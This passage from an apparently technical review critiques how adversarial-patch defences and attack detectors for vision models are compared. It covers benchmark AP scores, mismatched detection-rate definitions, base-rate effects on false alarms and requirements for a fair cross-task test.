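On DM-NAP, NutNet's overlap was only 13, yet the AP with NutNet was 81. A defence probably doesn't have to cover the whole patch, because covering part of the pattern may be enough to break it. A defence that marks the patch well can still do harm if it also covers part of the person.

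How much a defence can raise AP also depends on the AP without it. GNAP and DM-NAP patches look natural and hide relatively few people from the detector, so a defence has less AP to recover. NAPGuard raised AP by 42.64 points on T-SEA and only 7.78 on GNAP, although its final AP was slightly higher on GNAP.

Zheng and colleagues recommend scoring defences by AP for people rather than patch location because AP for people closely tracks how well a defence works. That is true almost by definition, since AP for people is close to what they mean by a working defence. An attack detector only has to notice that there is a patch, so neither score measures how well it does its job. The benchmark's main results also don't include how often each defence would raise a false alarm on clean photographs, so they can't be compared with SpaNN's accuracy scores.

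Against a single T-SEA patch on YOLOv3, the remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, reached APs of 68.50 and 69.16, compared with 87.42 for NutNet and 32.20 with no defence. The main advantage of DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker is their mathematical guarantees, which these scores don't reflect because AP under one attack doesn't show how well a defence would work against a stronger attack. NutNet has no guarantee against stronger attacks.

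Training data can matter more than the choice of method. Retraining SAC on the benchmark's data raised its AP on AdvCloak patches from 4.17 to 71.29, even though that data contained no AdvCloak patches. On average, retraining raised the AP of three defences by 15.09 points. If a table compares one team's retrained detector with another team's detector as downloaded, the difference in scores may therefore mostly reflect their training data.

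### 99.9% against 19%

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* reports a "detection rate" of 99.9% for its comparison of boxes and masks, and 19% for RobustDet. RobustDet, from 2022, is a method for making an object detector more robust to attacks by changing its layers, rather than an attack detector.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit had to define "detection rate" in two ways to compare their method with RobustDet. Their method's 99.9% is the share of attacked images that raise an alarm, while RobustDet's 19% is the share of attacked images on which the object detector's boxes agree well enough with the human annotations.

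An alarm can warn a car that something is wrong, but it doesn't correct the boxes. The ordinary Faster R-CNN's mAP fell to 0.18, which would leave the car with practically no usable output. The version with RobustDet kept an mAP of 6.2, which is also poor.

We can put both methods on one scale by counting the images that a system either flags or handles correctly. RobustDet never flags anything, so it would still score 19%, and the comparison of boxes and masks would score at least 99.9%. But a system that flags every image would score 100%, so this number means little without the results on clean images. Chen and colleagues don't report the false positive rate at the threshold they used.

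RobustDet's mAP on clean images was only 19.8, compared with 30.2 for the ordinary network, so it might have failed on some of the 81% of images it missed even without an attack.

The agreement threshold probably also favours the boxes and masks. Two similar networks often make the same mistakes on a clean image, which raises their agreement. An object detector compared with human annotations loses points for every mistake, so the same threshold is harder to reach. Chen and colleagues also had to rebuild RobustDet for a different network and dataset, and they acknowledge that better training settings might improve it.

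The paper also uses 99.9 for two different quantities, the AUC of the best pairs of networks and the detection rate at one threshold, so the figure needs care. The comparison of size and speed is sounder because both methods ran on the same hardware. The boxes and masks needed 350 MB and processed 20 frames per second, while RobustDet needed 643 MB and processed 11.

### How many alarms are real?

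All these scores come from tests in which attacks are common, often half of the images. In most deployed systems, attacks should be rare. Suppose an attack detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs, and 1 input in 10,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, or about 1 in 106.

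The general formula is:

share of real alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of inputs that are attacks, d is the detection rate, and f is the false positive rate. On a balanced test, where p is 0.5, 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct.

Better detection hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 attacks, 1 alarm in 101 would be real. Fewer false alarms help much more:

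| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |

The table uses a fixed detection rate of 95%, but a stricter threshold normally lowers it. If clean and attacked images have normally distributed scores with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 83% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 33% at 0.01%. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at such low false positive rates, so AUROC is a poor guide when attacks are rare.

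Most tests are also too small to measure such low rates. With 1,000 clean images, one false alarm means a rate of 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.01%, a researcher would need about 30,000 independent clean images without any false alarms. Even NIST's test, with 21,218 genuine stills, is too small.

### One per cent of what?

A false positive rate of 1% also produces far more false alarms for a car's camera than for a gate. A gate with 1,000 entries a day would have 10 daily false alarms, and a guard could check each one. A camera at 30 frames per second would have one about every three seconds, or 1,080 an hour.

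At 5%, the false positive rate at which Klingner and colleagues measured detection, the same camera would have 90 false alarms a minute.

A car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting. If frames were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce three consecutive false alarms about once in a million frames, or roughly once in nine hours of driving. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a false alarm in one will probably recur in the next, and three in a row would be much more common than that. Waiting also gives a successful attack more time to do damage.

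The unit also matters for missed attacks. If a printed patch is in view for 60 frames, an attack detector that catches 50% of attacked frames may still flag it several times. At the gate, the attacker may need to get through only once. To compare a rate per frame with a rate per entry, both must therefore be converted into measures an operator experiences, such as false alarms per day and the share of complete attacks that go unnoticed.

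### Which comparisons hold up?

| Comparison | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| LiBRe and LID in the same test by Wang and colleagues | Sound | Same images, attacks and measure, although the ranking may change with other attacks |
| Patch defences by AP for people in the 2025 benchmark | Sound | Measures protection of people, not alarms; a lead of half a point means little |
| LiBRe on ImageNet, faces and COCO in the tests by Deng and colleagues | Sound under conditions | Shows that the method works on each task, but not which task is harder, because networks, data and settings differ |
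| SpaNN on classification and object detection | Sound under conditions | Needs equally new patches, similar patch sizes and a matching definition of an effective attack |
| APCER for faces and the miss rate of an image classifier's attack detector | Sound under conditions | Needs the same false positive rate and separate results for each attack |
| Boxes and masks (99.9%) and RobustDet (19%) | Unsound as published | Would need one definition for both, plus results on clean images |
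| LiBRe's 0.996 in one paper and 0.535 in another, as a comparison of objects with faces | Unsound | Budget, attack, data and implementation all changed |
| AP for finding patches and AP for finding people | Unsound | The boxes contain different things |
| A score against ordinary attacks and one against informed attacks | Unsound | The attacker's knowledge can change the result more than the task does |
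| 1% false positives per frame and 1% per gate entry | Unsound | Needs conversion to alarms per hour or day |

### What a cross-task test would need

The cleanest test would use one set of photographs that show both objects and recognisable faces, and one backbone with a separate output part for each task. Differences in the results would then be much more likely to come from the task. Researchers running such a test should hold the following fixed:

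- the photographs, their resolution and their compression
- the backbone and its training data
- the perturbation budget, or the patch's size relative to the image
- what the attacker knows, and how many steps the attack may take
- the amount of data and tuning available to the attack detector on each task

They should then report:

- whether they moved the trained attack detector unchanged or trained it again for each task
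- what counts as an effective attack on each task, and separate results for effective and ineffective attacks
- the detection rate for each attack, including the worst, at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%
- the number of clean images behind each false positive rate
- the protected model's performance on clean images with and without the defence
- false alarms per hour for video and per day for a gate
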